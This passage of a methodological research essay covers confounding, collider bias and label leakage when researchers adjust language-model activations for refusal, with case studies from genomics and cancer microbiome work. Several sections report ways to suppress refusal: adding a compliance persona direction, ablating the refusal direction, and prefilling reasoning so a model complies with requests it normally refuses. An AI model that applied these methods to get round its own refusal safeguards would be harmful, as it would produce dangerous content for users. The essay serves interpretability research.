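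Lee and colleagues tested the correction under ideal conditions, since it assumed exactly the kind of noise they had added. They don't give a threshold for real data, because it would depend on the size of the noise and of the signal. Most of the microbial collections listed in a later review, *Using genome-wide expression compendia to study microorganisms* (Lee, Reiter and colleagues, 2022), had no batch correction.

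Researchers who study activations face the same choice when they subtract the average for each topic, template or source. If every template has one prompt with the value and one without, subtracting the template's mean leaves the full difference between them. If the value varies only from one template to another, the subtraction removes that difference completely. Whether the value varies within each template therefore matters more than the average number of prompts per template.

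### How a probe can remove the wrong features

Methods that find the nuisance by training a probe, such as iterative nullspace projection, can remove too much. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved that the probe may use features of the main task even when the nuisance's own features predict the nuisance perfectly.

Their proof concerns classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. Suppose the first coordinate carries the nuisance and the second carries the task. Most examples with the nuisance are at (1, 1), and a few are at (3, −1). Most examples without it are at (−1, −1), and a few are at (−3, 1). The sign of the first coordinate identifies the nuisance every time, with a margin of 1. The direction (1, 1) also classifies every example correctly but has a margin of 1.41,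 so the classifier uses that direction.

Projecting out this direction moves both large groups, which contain most of the examples, to (0, 0) and erases their task information. It moves the two small groups to (2, −2) and (−2, 2), where the nuisance is still easy to read.

To test this on language models, Kumar and colleagues first trained task classifiers on data in which the nuisance never varied. The classifiers could not rely on the nuisance, so removing it should not have affected them. One task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the nuisance was the presence of words such as "nobody" and "never". Whenever contradiction was correlated with the presence of these words, repeated projection reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. In two sets of tweets, with the author's gender or race as the nuisance, accuracy fell below 60%.

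Stopping early did not solve the problem. In an artificial dataset where the labels agreed 80% of the time, accuracy began to drop at the seventh projection. By then, changing only the nuisance moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, although the original classifier had not used the nuisance.

LEACE, published a year later, avoids the repeated projections, but it still removes part of the target when labels are correlated, as the 16% loss in the toy dataset showed. Kumar and colleagues' results also weaken a common inference. If a value becomes harder to read after a researcher removes refusal, the model doesn't necessarily use refusal to represent that value, because the removal may also have erased part of the value.

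### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Even a perfect estimate of the nuisance doesn't tell a researcher whether to adjust for it. That depends on what causes what. An arrow below means "influences":

Confounder: value ← nuisance → activations

Mediator: value → nuisance → activations

Collider: value → nuisance ← another cause → activations

A *confounder* influences both the target and the outcome, here the activations, so the two are associated even if neither affects the other. Adjusting for it removes this false association. A *mediator* is a step through which the target affects the outcome, so adjusting for it removes part of that effect. A *collider* is a variable with two or more causes. Comparing only cases with the same value of the collider makes its causes associated, even if they are unrelated in general.

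Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) show in *Not always towards the null* that adjusting for a mediator can exaggerate or reverse an effect, although researchers often assume it only makes the effect look smaller. In their simulation, education raises the risk of breast cancer by some routes but lowers it by reducing smoking. Higher education raised the risk by 2 percentage points overall. Adjusting for smoking blocked the protective route and raised the estimate to 13 points. If a target acts only through the mediator, adjusting for the mediator leaves no effect.

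In the toy dataset, the difference in means, v + 4r, is contaminated only if something unrelated to the value, such as the choice of prompts, made the value and refusal occur together. If the value itself raises the refusal rate from 30% to 70%, v + 4r is the value's total effect on the activations, and v is only the part that does not pass through refusal. The activations are identical in both cases, so analyzing them cannot show which case holds.

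Joint regression returns v either way. This is the right answer for a researcher who wants a representation of the value distinct from the refusal it causes, but not for one who wants to know everything the value changes. At a late layer, the model might represent the value only as a decision to refuse. The difference in means would then be 4r, and adjusting for refusal would leave nothing to find.

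Adjusting for a collider distorts the result more. Suppose half of the prompts express the value and, independently, half are harmful, and the model refuses any prompt with either property. Harm adds 3 along a third coordinate, and the value and refusal have the same effects as before. Among refused prompts, all of those without the value are harmful, since nothing else could have caused the refusal, but only half of those with the value are harmful. Comparing only refused prompts therefore makes the value look like an absence of harm.

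| Estimate of the value's effect | Result | Cosine with v |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | (5.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.71 |
| Regression with the refusal label | (0.6, 0.8, −1.5) | 0.55 |
| Projecting out refusal, estimated from the same prompts | (0.17, 0.52, −1.04) | 0.44 |
| Projecting out the true r | (0, 0.8, 0) | 0.80 |
| Regression with refusal and harm labels | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1.00 |

Regression on the refusal label removes all the refusal and adds a false harm component that is longer than v. The projection has the same problem because refused prompts are more often harmful than answered ones, so the estimated refusal direction contains harm. Labelling harm as well solves the problem here if the effects are additive. This can't be checked in this dataset because it has no answered prompts with the value.

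Using only answered prompts has the same collider problem, because it also holds refusal fixed. Suppose the model refuses 10% of prompts with neither harm nor the value, 50% of those with one and 90% of those with both. Among the answered prompts, 17% of those with the value are harmful, compared with 36% of those without it. The design with four prompts per set avoids this by using the same request with and without the value, so harm is equal within each pair.

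### How principal components create false associations

Geneticists have found that a correction they use routinely can produce this kind of false association. A genome-wide association study tests hundreds of thousands of genetic variants, one at a time, for a link with a trait. Ancestry can confound the results, because many variants and traits differ between populations. Researchers therefore adjust for the leading principal components of the genotypes, which usually reflect ancestry.

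*Adjusting for principal components can induce collider bias in genome-wide association studies* (Grinde, Browning and colleagues, 2024) examined this practice in three groups of African Americans. These groups are admixed, meaning that their members have ancestors from populations that were long separate, in this case mainly African and European. In all three groups, the first component correlated at more than 0.99 with the estimated share of African ancestry. The later components had almost no correlation with it, and many of them instead reflected a few short stretches of the genome, often on several chromosomes.

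The researchers then took real genotypes from one group and simulated a trait that depended on a single variant on chromosome 4:

- Without any adjustment, there were significant results on every chromosome.
- Adjusting for the first component left only the true result on chromosome 4.
- Adjusting for four components, as earlier studies of the same group had done, produced a false result on chromosome 6.
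- Adjusting for four components computed after removing variants that were strongly correlated with their neighbours left only the true result.

The variants on chromosomes 4 and 6 both contributed strongly to the extra components, which made those components colliders. To see how this works, let g₁ be the variant that affects the trait, g₂ one that does not, and suppose that a component is simply their sum, z = g₁ + g₂. If the trait is y = βg₁, then

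y = β(z − g₂) = βz − βg₂

A regression of the trait on g₂ and z fits perfectly but gives g₂ an effect of −β, although its true effect is zero. This happens because, among people with the same z, those with more g₂ have less g₁. A regression on g₁ and z gives the correct effect of β for g₁.

Grinde and colleagues found that the usual check for this problem, which looks for inflated test statistics across the whole genome, does not reliably detect it. False results might even replicate, because similar regions dominate the later components in different admixed populations. They simulated an effect larger than most real ones, and smaller effects produced fewer false results. In the European Americans they studied, each affected component reflected only one chromosome, so it could not link variants on different chromosomes.

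Genotypes are fixed at conception, but activations depend on many things in the prompt and the model. In this respect, activations are more like measurements of metabolites, the small molecules that cells process. *Collider bias correction for multiple covariates in GWAS* discusses a study of body mass index that adjusted for principal components of 249 metabolite measurements. Both genes and environment influence metabolites, so this adjustment could make a gene look related to body mass when it is related only to the metabolites.

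Principal components of activations also mix several causes. Suppose one component is the sum of a prompt's harm and its appeal to tradition, and only harm makes the model decline a task. In a regression that predicts declining from tradition and adjusts for this component, tradition will wrongly appear to make the model more willing to help. This is a reason to check which prompts score highest on a component before adjusting for it. If prompts with different labelled properties score high on the same component, that component may be a collider.

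### What makes a model refuse

Whether refusal is a confounder, a mediator or a collider depends on what causes it, and the best-supported cause is harm. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues steered models along separate harmfulness and refusal directions. Steering along the harmfulness direction could make a model treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgement of harm. This is the expected result if recognising harm leads to refusal, and not the other way round.

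*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a multilingual model in which harm was most readable in the middle layers, while the change in activations that accompanied refusal was largest in the late layers. The cosine between the harm direction and this change never exceeded 0.10. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) instead found that harm and refusal directions were closely aligned, at 0.76 to 0.97 of the attainable maximum, in models where it could estimate both. The models and methods differ, so neither result can be assumed to hold for other models. A small cosine also does not rule out a causal link between the harm and refusal directions.

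Values may also cause refusal. When Reblitz-Richardson ablated refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, the moral judgement score fell from 0.75 to 0.60, while ablating random directions left it at about 0.75. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the drop to Llama drawing on broad moral content when it refuses and settling on refusal early.

A model's reasoning can also affect whether it refuses. Reblitz-Richardson wrote the beginning of the reasoning for GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons before it answers. Text that argued against a request made the model refuse all seven of the benign requests tested, and text that defended a request made it comply with six of ten that it normally refused. The samples are small, but the effect is clear enough to suggest that values expressed in the reasoning could change whether the model refuses.

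### A persona that suppresses refusal

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* tests whether a character trait, compliance, causally affects refusal. The persona direction for this trait is the difference in mean activations between prompts that told the model to give full, direct answers and prompts that told it to be evasive. The researchers added this direction at layer 20 while two models responded to 313 harmful requests, then tried to restore refusal by either adding the refusal direction or projecting out the persona direction.

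| Intervention | Refusals, Llama-3.1-8B | Refusals, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Persona added, refusal added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Persona added, refusal added at layer 22 | 42.8% | 69.6% |
| Persona added, then projected out at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Persona added, random direction projected out at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

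Adding refusal before the persona restored no refusals, while adding it afterwards restored some in Llama and all in Qwen. Projecting out the persona direction at layer 22 also restored most or all refusals, but projecting out a random direction did not. The paper concludes that the persona controls whether the model expresses a refusal it has already computed.

Projecting out the persona at layer 20 restored refusals even more fully in Llama, to 96.8%, but this is weaker evidence because it largely undoes the addition at the layer where it was made. The layer 22 result shows that the persona's effect still depended on its own direction two layers later.

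The persona also did more than turn refusals into compliance. In Llama, 42% of the steered answers were harmful, and another 56% were neither harmful nor refusals, typically because they were incoherent or off topic. Steering caused no refusals or incoherent answers on 50 benign questions, so it had not damaged the model generally.

It is less certain that the direction represents a persona. Some of the evasive prompts told the model to refuse, so the difference in means probably includes part of the refusal direction with its sign reversed. The paper argues that the persona direction doesn't simply cancel refusal, because the cosine between the two directions was only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. But the researchers added the persona direction at three times a reference length. In Llama, this subtracts 3 × 0.18 = 0.54 reference lengths along the refusal direction, which might matter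 if the refusal signal is small. A persona direction computed from prompts that never mention refusing would be a better test.

If the paper's interpretation is right, how much signal is lost by removing refusal from data on this trait depends heavily on the method. Projecting the refusal direction out of Llama's persona direction removes only about 3% of its squared length. Adjusting for the refusal label loses far more. In a dataset with equal numbers of steered and unsteered prompts, refusal and the persona would have a correlation of −0.96. By the formula for effective size, only 8% of the information about the persona would remain, so 1,000 prompts would provide only as much information as about 80.

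### When to adjust for refusal

Whether to adjust for refusal depends on how refusal and the value came to be associated in the dataset, so an adjustment may be necessary in one study of a model but not in another study of the same model.

| Why refusal and the value coincide | Example | Effect of adjusting for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal affects the value label | A classifier counts every refusal as an expression of conformity | Removes contamination |
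| The choice of prompts affects both | Texts about security come from a set of hacking requests | Removes the refusal part of the contamination, but not the topic |
| The value causes refusal | A model refuses to help with cruelty because it represents benevolence | Removes the part of the value that acts through refusal |
| The value and harm both cause refusal | A model refuses requests that are dangerous or that offend against tradition | Makes the value look like an absence of harm, unless harm is also in the model |

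Adjusting for refusal is clearly justified in the first two rows. In the second row, also adjusting for the source of the prompts would account for the topic. In the third row, the adjusted result covers only the part of the value that doesn't act through refusal, and a researcher should describe it that way. In the last row, adjusting for refusal alone can be worse than not adjusting.

Steering can help determine which row applies. The researcher estimates a candidate value direction from prompts that the model answers, steers with it, and records whether the refusal rate changes. They then steer with the refusal direction at an early layer and record whether the value score changes at a later one. If only the first intervention has an effect, refusal is probably an effect of the value. Gilg and colleagues' preference direction meets the first condition, since steering with it overrode refusals.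 Adjusting for refusal could therefore remove part of the preference they were looking for.

If two directions overlap, each changes the other's score through geometry alone, so the test needs a random direction with the same cosine as a control. Estimating the value direction only from answered prompts can also reintroduce collider bias, unless those prompts are equally harmful with and without the value.

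When the causal order is unclear, it helps to look for the value in layers before refusal forms. In a model where refusal appears mainly in the late layers, a value direction from the middle layers needs less adjustment, and the adjustment removes less of it. Refusal seems to form early in Llama, so few of its layers may be suitable. Researchers who have to use a later layer can report the estimate with and without the adjustment. If the two estimates support different conclusions, the result depends on an assumption about what causes refusal, which readers need to know.

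## When the correction writes labels into the data

Overcorrection removes signal, but a correction can also add signal that the data never contained, a fault known as *leakage*. The correction itself puts information about a label, the nuisance or the test set into the data, where a classifier can find it. Leakage is easy to mistake for success because it raises accuracy.

### The cancer microbiome study

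Poore, Kopylova and colleagues (2020), in *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*, searched for traces of bacteria and viruses in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of sequenced tumours. They used 18,116 samples from 33 types of cancer and reported that most major types had their own microbial signature in the tumour and the blood. Most of their classifiers were 95% to 100% accurate. Several centres had sequenced the samples on different equipment, so the researchers first normalised the counts with Voom-SNM, which takes logarithms and then removes technical differences, such as those between centres.

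*Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (Gihawi, Ge and colleagues, 2023) compared the counts before and after this normalisation step. In one version of the data, the most important feature for recognising adrenocortical carcinoma (an adrenal gland cancer) was *Hepandensovirus*, a shrimp virus. None of the 79 samples of this cancer contained any reads (sequenced fragments) of it. After normalisation, 71 of them had the value 3.078874655. Only 77 other samples, out of 17,625 in total, had a value that low, so a single cutoff identified 90% of these cancers with very few false alarms.

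Normalisation added similar tags to other features. *Mulikevirus* had no reads in any of the 906 head and neck samples, yet its normalised values were higher in nearly all the tumours than in the normal tissue.

Gihawi and colleagues then tested how much a classifier could learn from such tags alone. They selected 12,803 tumours and 66 microbes for which every raw count was zero, replaced the zeros with the normalised values, and ran the original classification code. Across 32 cancer types, the median sensitivity (the share of cancers of that type the classifier recognised) was 0.94, and the median specificity (the share of other cancers it correctly excluded) was 0.90. For 14 types, the classifier did at least as well as the published one. Because the raw counts were identical for every tumour, all of this accuracy came from the normalisation.

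Separately, the raw counts were wrong because the software had counted human DNA as bacterial. For one bladder tumour, it reported 327,985 *Streptococcus* reads, where Gihawi and colleagues found one.

### How sequencing centres can tag a cancer

*Rethinking the tumor microbiome* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) traces the tags to the uneven distribution of cancer types across sequencing centres. Ten types, including adrenocortical carcinoma, came only from the University of North Carolina, and Washington University contributed only four types. A signal that identifies the centre therefore also narrows down the cancer type.

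In a simplified example, centre A handled every sample of one cancer, centre B handled all the others, and most microbes read 2 units higher at centre A. One virus has no reads anywhere, so its true difference between centres is zero. A correction that uses information from the other microbes to stabilise its estimates, as ComBat does with genes, might estimate a difference of 1 for this virus. Subtracting that estimate moves every sample from centre A to −1 and leaves every sample from centre B at 0, so values that were identical before the correction now perfectly separate the one cancer from the others.

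The real error may have been different, and Gihawi and colleagues could not determine exactly where the normalisation went wrong. A marker for the centre can't separate the ten cancer types that came only from North Carolina, although a finer technical variable, such as the hospital that supplied the tissue, might. The centre marker also doesn't explain why tumours and normal tissue from the same cancer type received different values. A normalisation that protected the difference between tumour and normal tissue could have caused this.

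### The reply and the retraction

The original team defended its findings in early 2024. In *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*, Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues (2024) point out that the normalisation did not use cancer type as an input. They also trained separate classifiers on raw and on normalised counts within each of seven sequencing centres. The two sets of classifiers had equivalent accuracy and relied on similar microbes. Shuffling the labels or the counts reduced accuracy equally in both.

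These tests don't answer the main objection. A normalisation can leak the cancer types without being given them if the centres largely reveal them. Within one centre, a marker for that centre is the same in every sample, so comparing classifiers centre by centre misses the most likely kind of leakage. The human DNA affected the raw and normalised counts alike, so agreement between them can't rule out that error either. The shuffling test would be informative if it was done before the normalisation, but it was probably done afterwards. Shuffling at that stage would separate the labels from any artificial tags as well as any real signal, so accuracy would have fallen whichever one the classifier relied on.

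*Nature* retracted the paper on 26 June 2024. According to the journal's notice, quoted in full in Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article* (2024), expert review confirmed problems with some findings and "the corresponding conclusions are no longer supported". All the authors agreed to the retraction. Rob Knight, who led the study, called it warranted but maintained that the major conclusions were true, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science*.

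By then, other papers had cited the study about 600 times, and more than a dozen had reused its data. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin withdrew one of these papers in *Retraction Note* after an updated analysis failed to reproduce their results.

The flawed analysis also passed a positive control. As Zhu and colleagues note, it correctly detected more human papillomavirus in patients whose cancers doctors had already linked to that virus. A correction can preserve a known effect while creating false ones, so a positive control can detect overcorrection but not leakage.

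### Confound-leakage

Much simpler corrections than the microbiome normalisation can also leak. *Confound-leakage* (Hamdan, Love and colleagues, 2023) studies confound regression, which predicts each feature from the nuisance with a linear regression and keeps the residual. Subtracting group averages to erase a label, as the version of LEACE that uses the true labels does, is the same operation.

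They tested an extreme case by treating the label they wanted to predict as the nuisance. Removing it should make prediction harder. In one test, a small decision tree, which classifies by a series of cutoffs, predicted whether a bank's customers would open a term deposit. The table gives the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance).

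| Features | Before regression | After regression |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Shuffled among customers | 0.48 | 0.99 |

Shuffling had removed any link between the features and the label, so the whole gain in the second row came from the correction. The change was hard to see in the data because the corrected features had a median correlation of 0.99 with the originals.

The same procedure improved prediction in eight of ten datasets with decision trees, seven with random forests (averages of many trees), seven with small neural networks and five with a nonlinear support vector machine. Linear models lost accuracy, as they should. Real nuisances only partly match the label, so Hamdan and colleagues also simulated nuisances whose correlation with the label ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, and found signs of leakage in five of the ten datasets.

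The toy dataset can show the mechanism if we add a third coordinate, unrelated to the value, that is 1 for questions and 0 for commands. By chance, 52% of the refused prompts are questions, compared with 48% of the answered ones. Regressing out refusal subtracts each group's average.

| Prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Refused question | 1 | 0.48 |
| Refused command | 0 | −0.52 |
| Answered question | 1 | 0.52 |
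| Answered command | 0 | −0.48 |

Before the correction, this coordinate predicts refusal 52% of the time. Afterward, a decision tree with cutoffs at −0.5, 0 and 0.5 identifies every refusal. Because refusal and the value coincide in 70% of the prompts, the tree can also predict the value 70% of the time. A researcher might conclude that the value can still be read from this coordinate after refusal is removed, even though the coordinate contained neither before the correction. A linear probe learns nothing here, because both groups now average zero.

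The leak disappears only if the two averages are exactly equal. Hamdan and colleagues confirmed this with a yes-or-no feature that was perfectly balanced between the classes. The AUC after correction was 0.50, but it rose to 1.00 when they swapped two randomly chosen values of the feature within each part of the data.

The correction can leak labels into continuous features through the shape of their distribution. Suppose that answered prompts form two equal clusters, at 0 and 4, and refused prompts form one cluster at 4, so they look the same as half of the answered ones. Subtracting each group's average moves the answered clusters to −2 and 2 and the refused cluster to 0, and two cutoffs now separate the groups completely. Skewed distributions cause a milder version of this problem. When Hamdan and colleagues regressed a random target out of 100 unrelated skewed features, a random forest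 trained on the result explained 23% of the target's variance on new data, compared with none when the features were normally distributed.

Unlike collider bias, confound-leakage can arise with any nuisance variable related to the target, regardless of what causes what.

### Leakage in studies of speech

Hamdan and colleagues found the same problem in a medical dataset. They used 6,016 speech measurements to distinguish people with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from people without it in a sample of 126. Regressing out age, sex, education and a depression score raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. Regressing out depression alone raised it to 0.91. With shuffled speech measurements, regressing out depression still gave an AUC of 0.84. The depression score correlated at 0.61 with the diagnosis, so a classifier that seemed to detect ADHD independently of depression was probably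 detecting depression.

In *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance*, Kuhles, Hamdan and colleagues (2025) report this problem in their own work. They tried to predict 66 cognitive test scores from the speech of 231 healthy people, after regressing out sex, age and education. Only two scores, the times on the two parts of the Trail Making Test, were reasonably predictable. Both measure cognitive flexibility, which earlier research had linked to speech, so the result looked plausible. But both predictions were worse without the correction.

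They then shuffled the speech features 1,000 times and repeated the analysis each time. For the first part of the test, the model explained 26% of the variance, but 20% of the shuffled datasets did at least as well. For the second part, it explained about 21%, and only 1.7% of the shuffled datasets matched that. Some of the second result may therefore be real, but the first could be entirely leakage, even though the model explained more of the variance there.

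### Which corrections of activations can leak

Nobody seems to have measured confound-leakage in language model activations, but the mechanism indicates which corrections are at risk.

Projecting out a fixed direction applies the same formula to every prompt without using the prompt's label. If the direction was computed from other prompts, the projection cannot add information about refusal to a new prompt's activations. A nonlinear probe may still read refusal from the projected activations, perhaps more easily than before, but only by using information that was already there. The usual form of LEACE is safe in the same way.

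Regression on the refusal label and the version of LEACE that uses true labels both subtract an amount that depends on whether the model refused the prompt. They can therefore add information about refusal to activations that did not contain it. This does little harm to a difference in means, but trees, neural network probes and clustering could all detect the added information.

Numerical precision might also matter. Many models run in bfloat16, which stores numbers between 1 and 2 in steps of about 0.008. Subtracting group averages at a higher precision shifts refused and answered prompts off this grid by different amounts, and a flexible probe could learn the offsets. Hamdan and colleagues rounded a random feature to one decimal place and then regressed out an unrelated target. A decision tree explained 70% of the target's variance afterwards, compared with none when they skipped the rounding.

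Sparse autoencoder features are especially vulnerable because, like the microbe counts, they are mostly zeros. Suppose a feature is inactive on 95% of prompts and averages 0.03 over refused prompts and 0.01 over answered ones. Subtracting each group's average gives every inactive refused prompt the value −0.03 and every inactive answered prompt the value −0.01. A cutoff at −0.02 then correctly classifies more than 95% of prompts as refused or answered. Researchers using a nonlinear method on such features should avoid subtracting averages by label.

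### Correcting before the split

Researchers usually measure a classifier's accuracy by cross-validation. They divide the data into parts, train on all but one, test on the part left out, and repeat until each part has been the test set. This gives a fair estimate only if the test part doesn't influence training, and a correction fitted to the whole dataset beforehand breaks that condition.

In *Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates*, Soneson, Gerster and Delorenzi (2014) measured this bias with simulations based on real gene expression data. They divided samples at random into two groups, so that no gene truly differed between them, and added a batch effect. On new data without the batch effect, every classifier was wrong about 50% of the time, as expected by chance. Cross-validation gave a fair estimate of the error when the groups were evenly spread over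 the batches, but increasingly underestimated it as group and batch became more confounded. It estimated an error of 0% when each group had its own batch.

Soneson and colleagues then ran ComBat on the whole dataset before cross-validation, with the groups protected. Under intermediate and strong confounding, the estimates were still too optimistic because ComBat had kept the part of the batch effect that looked like a group difference in both the training and test samples. In other simulations, where some genes did differ between the groups and confounding was mild, the correction produced better classifiers and the bias was negligible.

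When group and batch coincided completely, there was no group difference left to protect, so they ran ComBat without protection. Cross-validation then often gave error rates far above 50%. The correction had made each gene's average equal in the two groups over the whole dataset, so any difference among the training samples had to be reversed among the test samples. Suppose each group has ten samples, two of which are in the test set. If a gene averages 0.1 higher in group 2 among the training samples, it must average 0.4 lower in group 2 among the test samples, so the classifier learns the wrong sign for every such gene.

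The same thing can happen when a researcher erases refusal from all prompts and then cross-validates a refusal probe. In that case, an accuracy well below 50% is a sign of leakage, not of especially thorough erasure.

If a refusal direction is fitted partly on test prompts, projecting it out will also appear to remove more of the refusal signal than it does. Similarly, an eraser looks perfect when it is tested on the prompts used to fit it.

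### Corrections that use value labels

Fitting a correction only on the training data doesn't prevent leakage if applying it requires the test labels. Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines* by predicting people's ages from brain scans after using a version of ComBat to correct for the research site. In one dataset, four sites each covered a different age range, and in the other, the sites covered the same ages. The table gives the average error in years.

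| Correction | Ages differ by site | Same ages at every site |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.20 | 6.31 |
| Fitted to all scans before the split | 3.82 | 6.03 |
| Fitted to training scans, age protected | 4.28 | 6.15 |
| Fitted to training scans, age not protected | 15.93 | 6.04 |
| PrettYharmonize | 4.12 | 6.31 |

The third correction keeps the training and test data separate, but applying it to a test scan requires the person's true age, which the model is meant to predict. When the age signal was not protected, the correction removed it along with the site signal, and the model predicted roughly the average age for everyone. When the sites covered the same ages, the choice of correction made little difference.

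PrettYharmonize, Nieto and colleagues' own method, corrects each test scan several times, assuming a different age each time. One model makes a prediction from each corrected copy, and another combines the predictions, so the method doesn't need the true test labels. Its low error in the first dataset is weak evidence of a better age signal, because a model could narrow down the age just by identifying the site. On simulated data that contained only site effects, where perfect removal would give 50% accuracy, PrettYharmonize scored 52% to 59% and an uncorrected model scored 75% to 83%.

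Protecting value labels can cause leakage even if the researcher never looks at the test prompts' value labels. Suppose that activations consist of refusal plus 4,096 dimensions of independent noise, that the value has no effect on them, and that the value and refusal coincide as often as in the toy dataset. A researcher fits a joint regression to 320 prompts, subtracts the estimated refusal effect from the activations of every refused prompt, and tests a difference-in-means probe for the value on 80 other prompts. The probe would still be right about 68% of the time.

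The cause is the error in the estimated refusal effect. With so few prompts, this error is a vector about 7.8 units long, and the correction subtracts it from every refused prompt in both the training and test sets. The subtracted vector marks which prompts were refused, and this helps predict the value because 70% of refused prompts express it. With 20,000 prompts in total, the accuracy would fall to about 53%. The leak is also smaller in real activations, which vary along fewer directions than these do.

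Leaving the value labels out of the regression would lower the accuracy to 50%, but it would also remove part of any real value signal. It is better to keep them and test the probe on prompts where the value and refusal are unrelated. The tag is still present on those prompts, but it no longer helps predict the value.

### Freezing the correction

Medical tests need a correction that works on one new patient at a time, with neither the diagnosis nor the batch effect known. Parker, Corrada Bravo and Leek (2018), in *Removing batch effects for prediction problems with frozen surrogate variable analysis*, adapted surrogate variable analysis for this purpose:

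1. Run surrogate variable analysis on the training samples, whose groups are known, and subtract the estimated effects of the hidden factors.
2. Train a classifier on the cleaned samples.
3. Store the effect of each hidden factor on each gene, along with a weight for each gene. The weight is the estimated probability that the gene responds to the hidden factors and not to the group.
4. For a new sample, use the stored weights to estimate its hidden factors from its own measurements.
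5. Subtract their effects, using the stored values, and apply the classifier.

The fourth step adds the new sample to the training data and repeats the decomposition. A faster version reuses the original decomposition. In a simulation with 100 training samples and 100 new ones, the faster version took 1.3 seconds instead of 133.9 and was usually a little less accurate.

Parker and colleagues tested the method on nine real datasets. It significantly improved accuracy in five, with the largest gain from 0.61 to 0.69, and made no clear difference in the other four. In simulations, the benefit faded when the correlation between batch and group exceeded 0.85, because the first step could no longer separate the two. The method assumes that hidden factors affect new samples in the same way as the training samples. Hornung, Causeur and Bernau use the term "addon normalization" for the general principle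 of adjusting test data with estimates from the training data alone.

The principle is easy to follow with activations, because a stored direction is all that's needed to apply a projection to new prompts. In each round of cross-validation, the researcher estimates the refusal direction from the training prompts and applies it unchanged to the test prompts. The same rule covers everything else chosen from the data, including the layer, the number of components to remove and any neutral components. Prompts that share a template or belong to the same matched set should stay in the same fold, or the training data will contain near copies of the test prompts.

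### The shuffled-feature check

Hamdan and colleagues' shuffling test can detect leakage in almost any combination of correction and probe. For activations, it would go as follows:

1. Run the whole analysis with and without the correction. If the correction raises the probe's accuracy, either it has revealed a masked signal or it has leaked.
2. Shuffle each activation dimension separately among the prompts, leaving the value and refusal labels where they are.
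3. Run the whole analysis again on the shuffled activations, including the estimation of the correction. The probe should now perform at chance.
4. Repeat the shuffling, 1,000 times if possible, and count how often the shuffled accuracy matches or exceeds the real one.

The shuffling must come before the correction, or it will also break up the labels that the correction writes into the data. One round is usually enough to reveal a large leak, while many rounds show whether part of the result is real, as in Kuhles and colleagues' study. Shuffling each dimension separately also destroys the correlations between dimensions, which could change the size of a leak, so it makes sense to repeat the check by shuffling whole activation vectors among the prompts.

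The check misses leaks that depend on how a feature is distributed within each nuisance group, as in the example with clusters at 0 and 4, because shuffling across groups erases that pattern. Hamdan and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated feature that was related to the target only through the nuisance. Regressing out the nuisance raised the explained variance from 29% to 42%, but when they shuffled the feature across groups, the explained variance was about zero both before and after the regression. When they shuffled the feature only within each nuisance group, the same rise reappeared.

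For refusal, this means shuffling the value labels separately within the refused prompts and within the answered prompts. Any remaining link between the activations and the value then comes from refusal, so a probe may beat chance before the correction but should not afterwards. This version is practical when the nuisance has only a few categories, but difficult with several nuisances or a continuous one. Hamdan and colleagues know of no procedure that can rule out leakage completely.

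Researchers who use sparse autoencoder features can also copy Gihawi and colleagues' test with the table of zeros. They would train a probe on the corrected values of features that are inactive on every prompt in the dataset. Any accuracy above chance must come from the correction.

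## Removing the signal while the model runs

Most of the corrections so far change recorded activations after the model has run. Ablation changes activations during the run, so every later layer works from the altered values. In the toy dataset, both approaches change the refused prompt with the value from (10.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.8). Changing the recorded activations affects only the analysis, because the model has already refused. If the change happens during the run, the next layer receives (0, 0.8), so the model may begin to answer instead of refusing, and the new text becomes part of its input as it continues.

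Ablating refusal while the model runs can bring out behaviour that refusal prevented, which researchers cannot see in recorded activations. But they are then studying a changed model, whose behaviour is only indirect evidence about the original. The ablation also weakens the model's safety behaviour.

### How later layers respond

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation across several models, though it was imperfect and noisy. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the components that seem to compensate were already opposing the ablated one in the intact model. Suppose one component adds 5 to a score and a later one subtracts 40% of whatever the first added, leaving 3. Removing the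 first component also removes the opposition, so the score falls by 3 instead of 5, although nothing has repaired the damage. On either account, if ablating a direction has only a small effect, that doesn't show the direction is unimportant.

Ablation also sets the score along the direction to zero, which may be an unusual value. In the toy dataset, answered prompts score close to zero along r, so ablation makes refused prompts look like answered ones. But if answered prompts scored 20 and refused ones 30, zero would be far outside the range that later layers normally receive. Setting the score to the dataset's average would be a milder change.

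The effect of ablation also depends on the layer. In *Steering the Language Axis*, a small Qwen model was writing text with 89% Chinese characters. Ablating the language direction in an early or middle layer hardly changed this share, while ablating it in the last layer cut it to 18%. The paper interprets this as the model defaulting to English, not as proof that Chinese depends on that one direction. Ablating refusal raises the same doubt, because the behaviour that appears may be something refusal was suppressing or just the altered model's default.

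### Refusal and the detection of injected concepts

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, used ablation to study whether models can notice interference with their own activations. The test comes from Jack Lindsey's 2025 work on Claude models:

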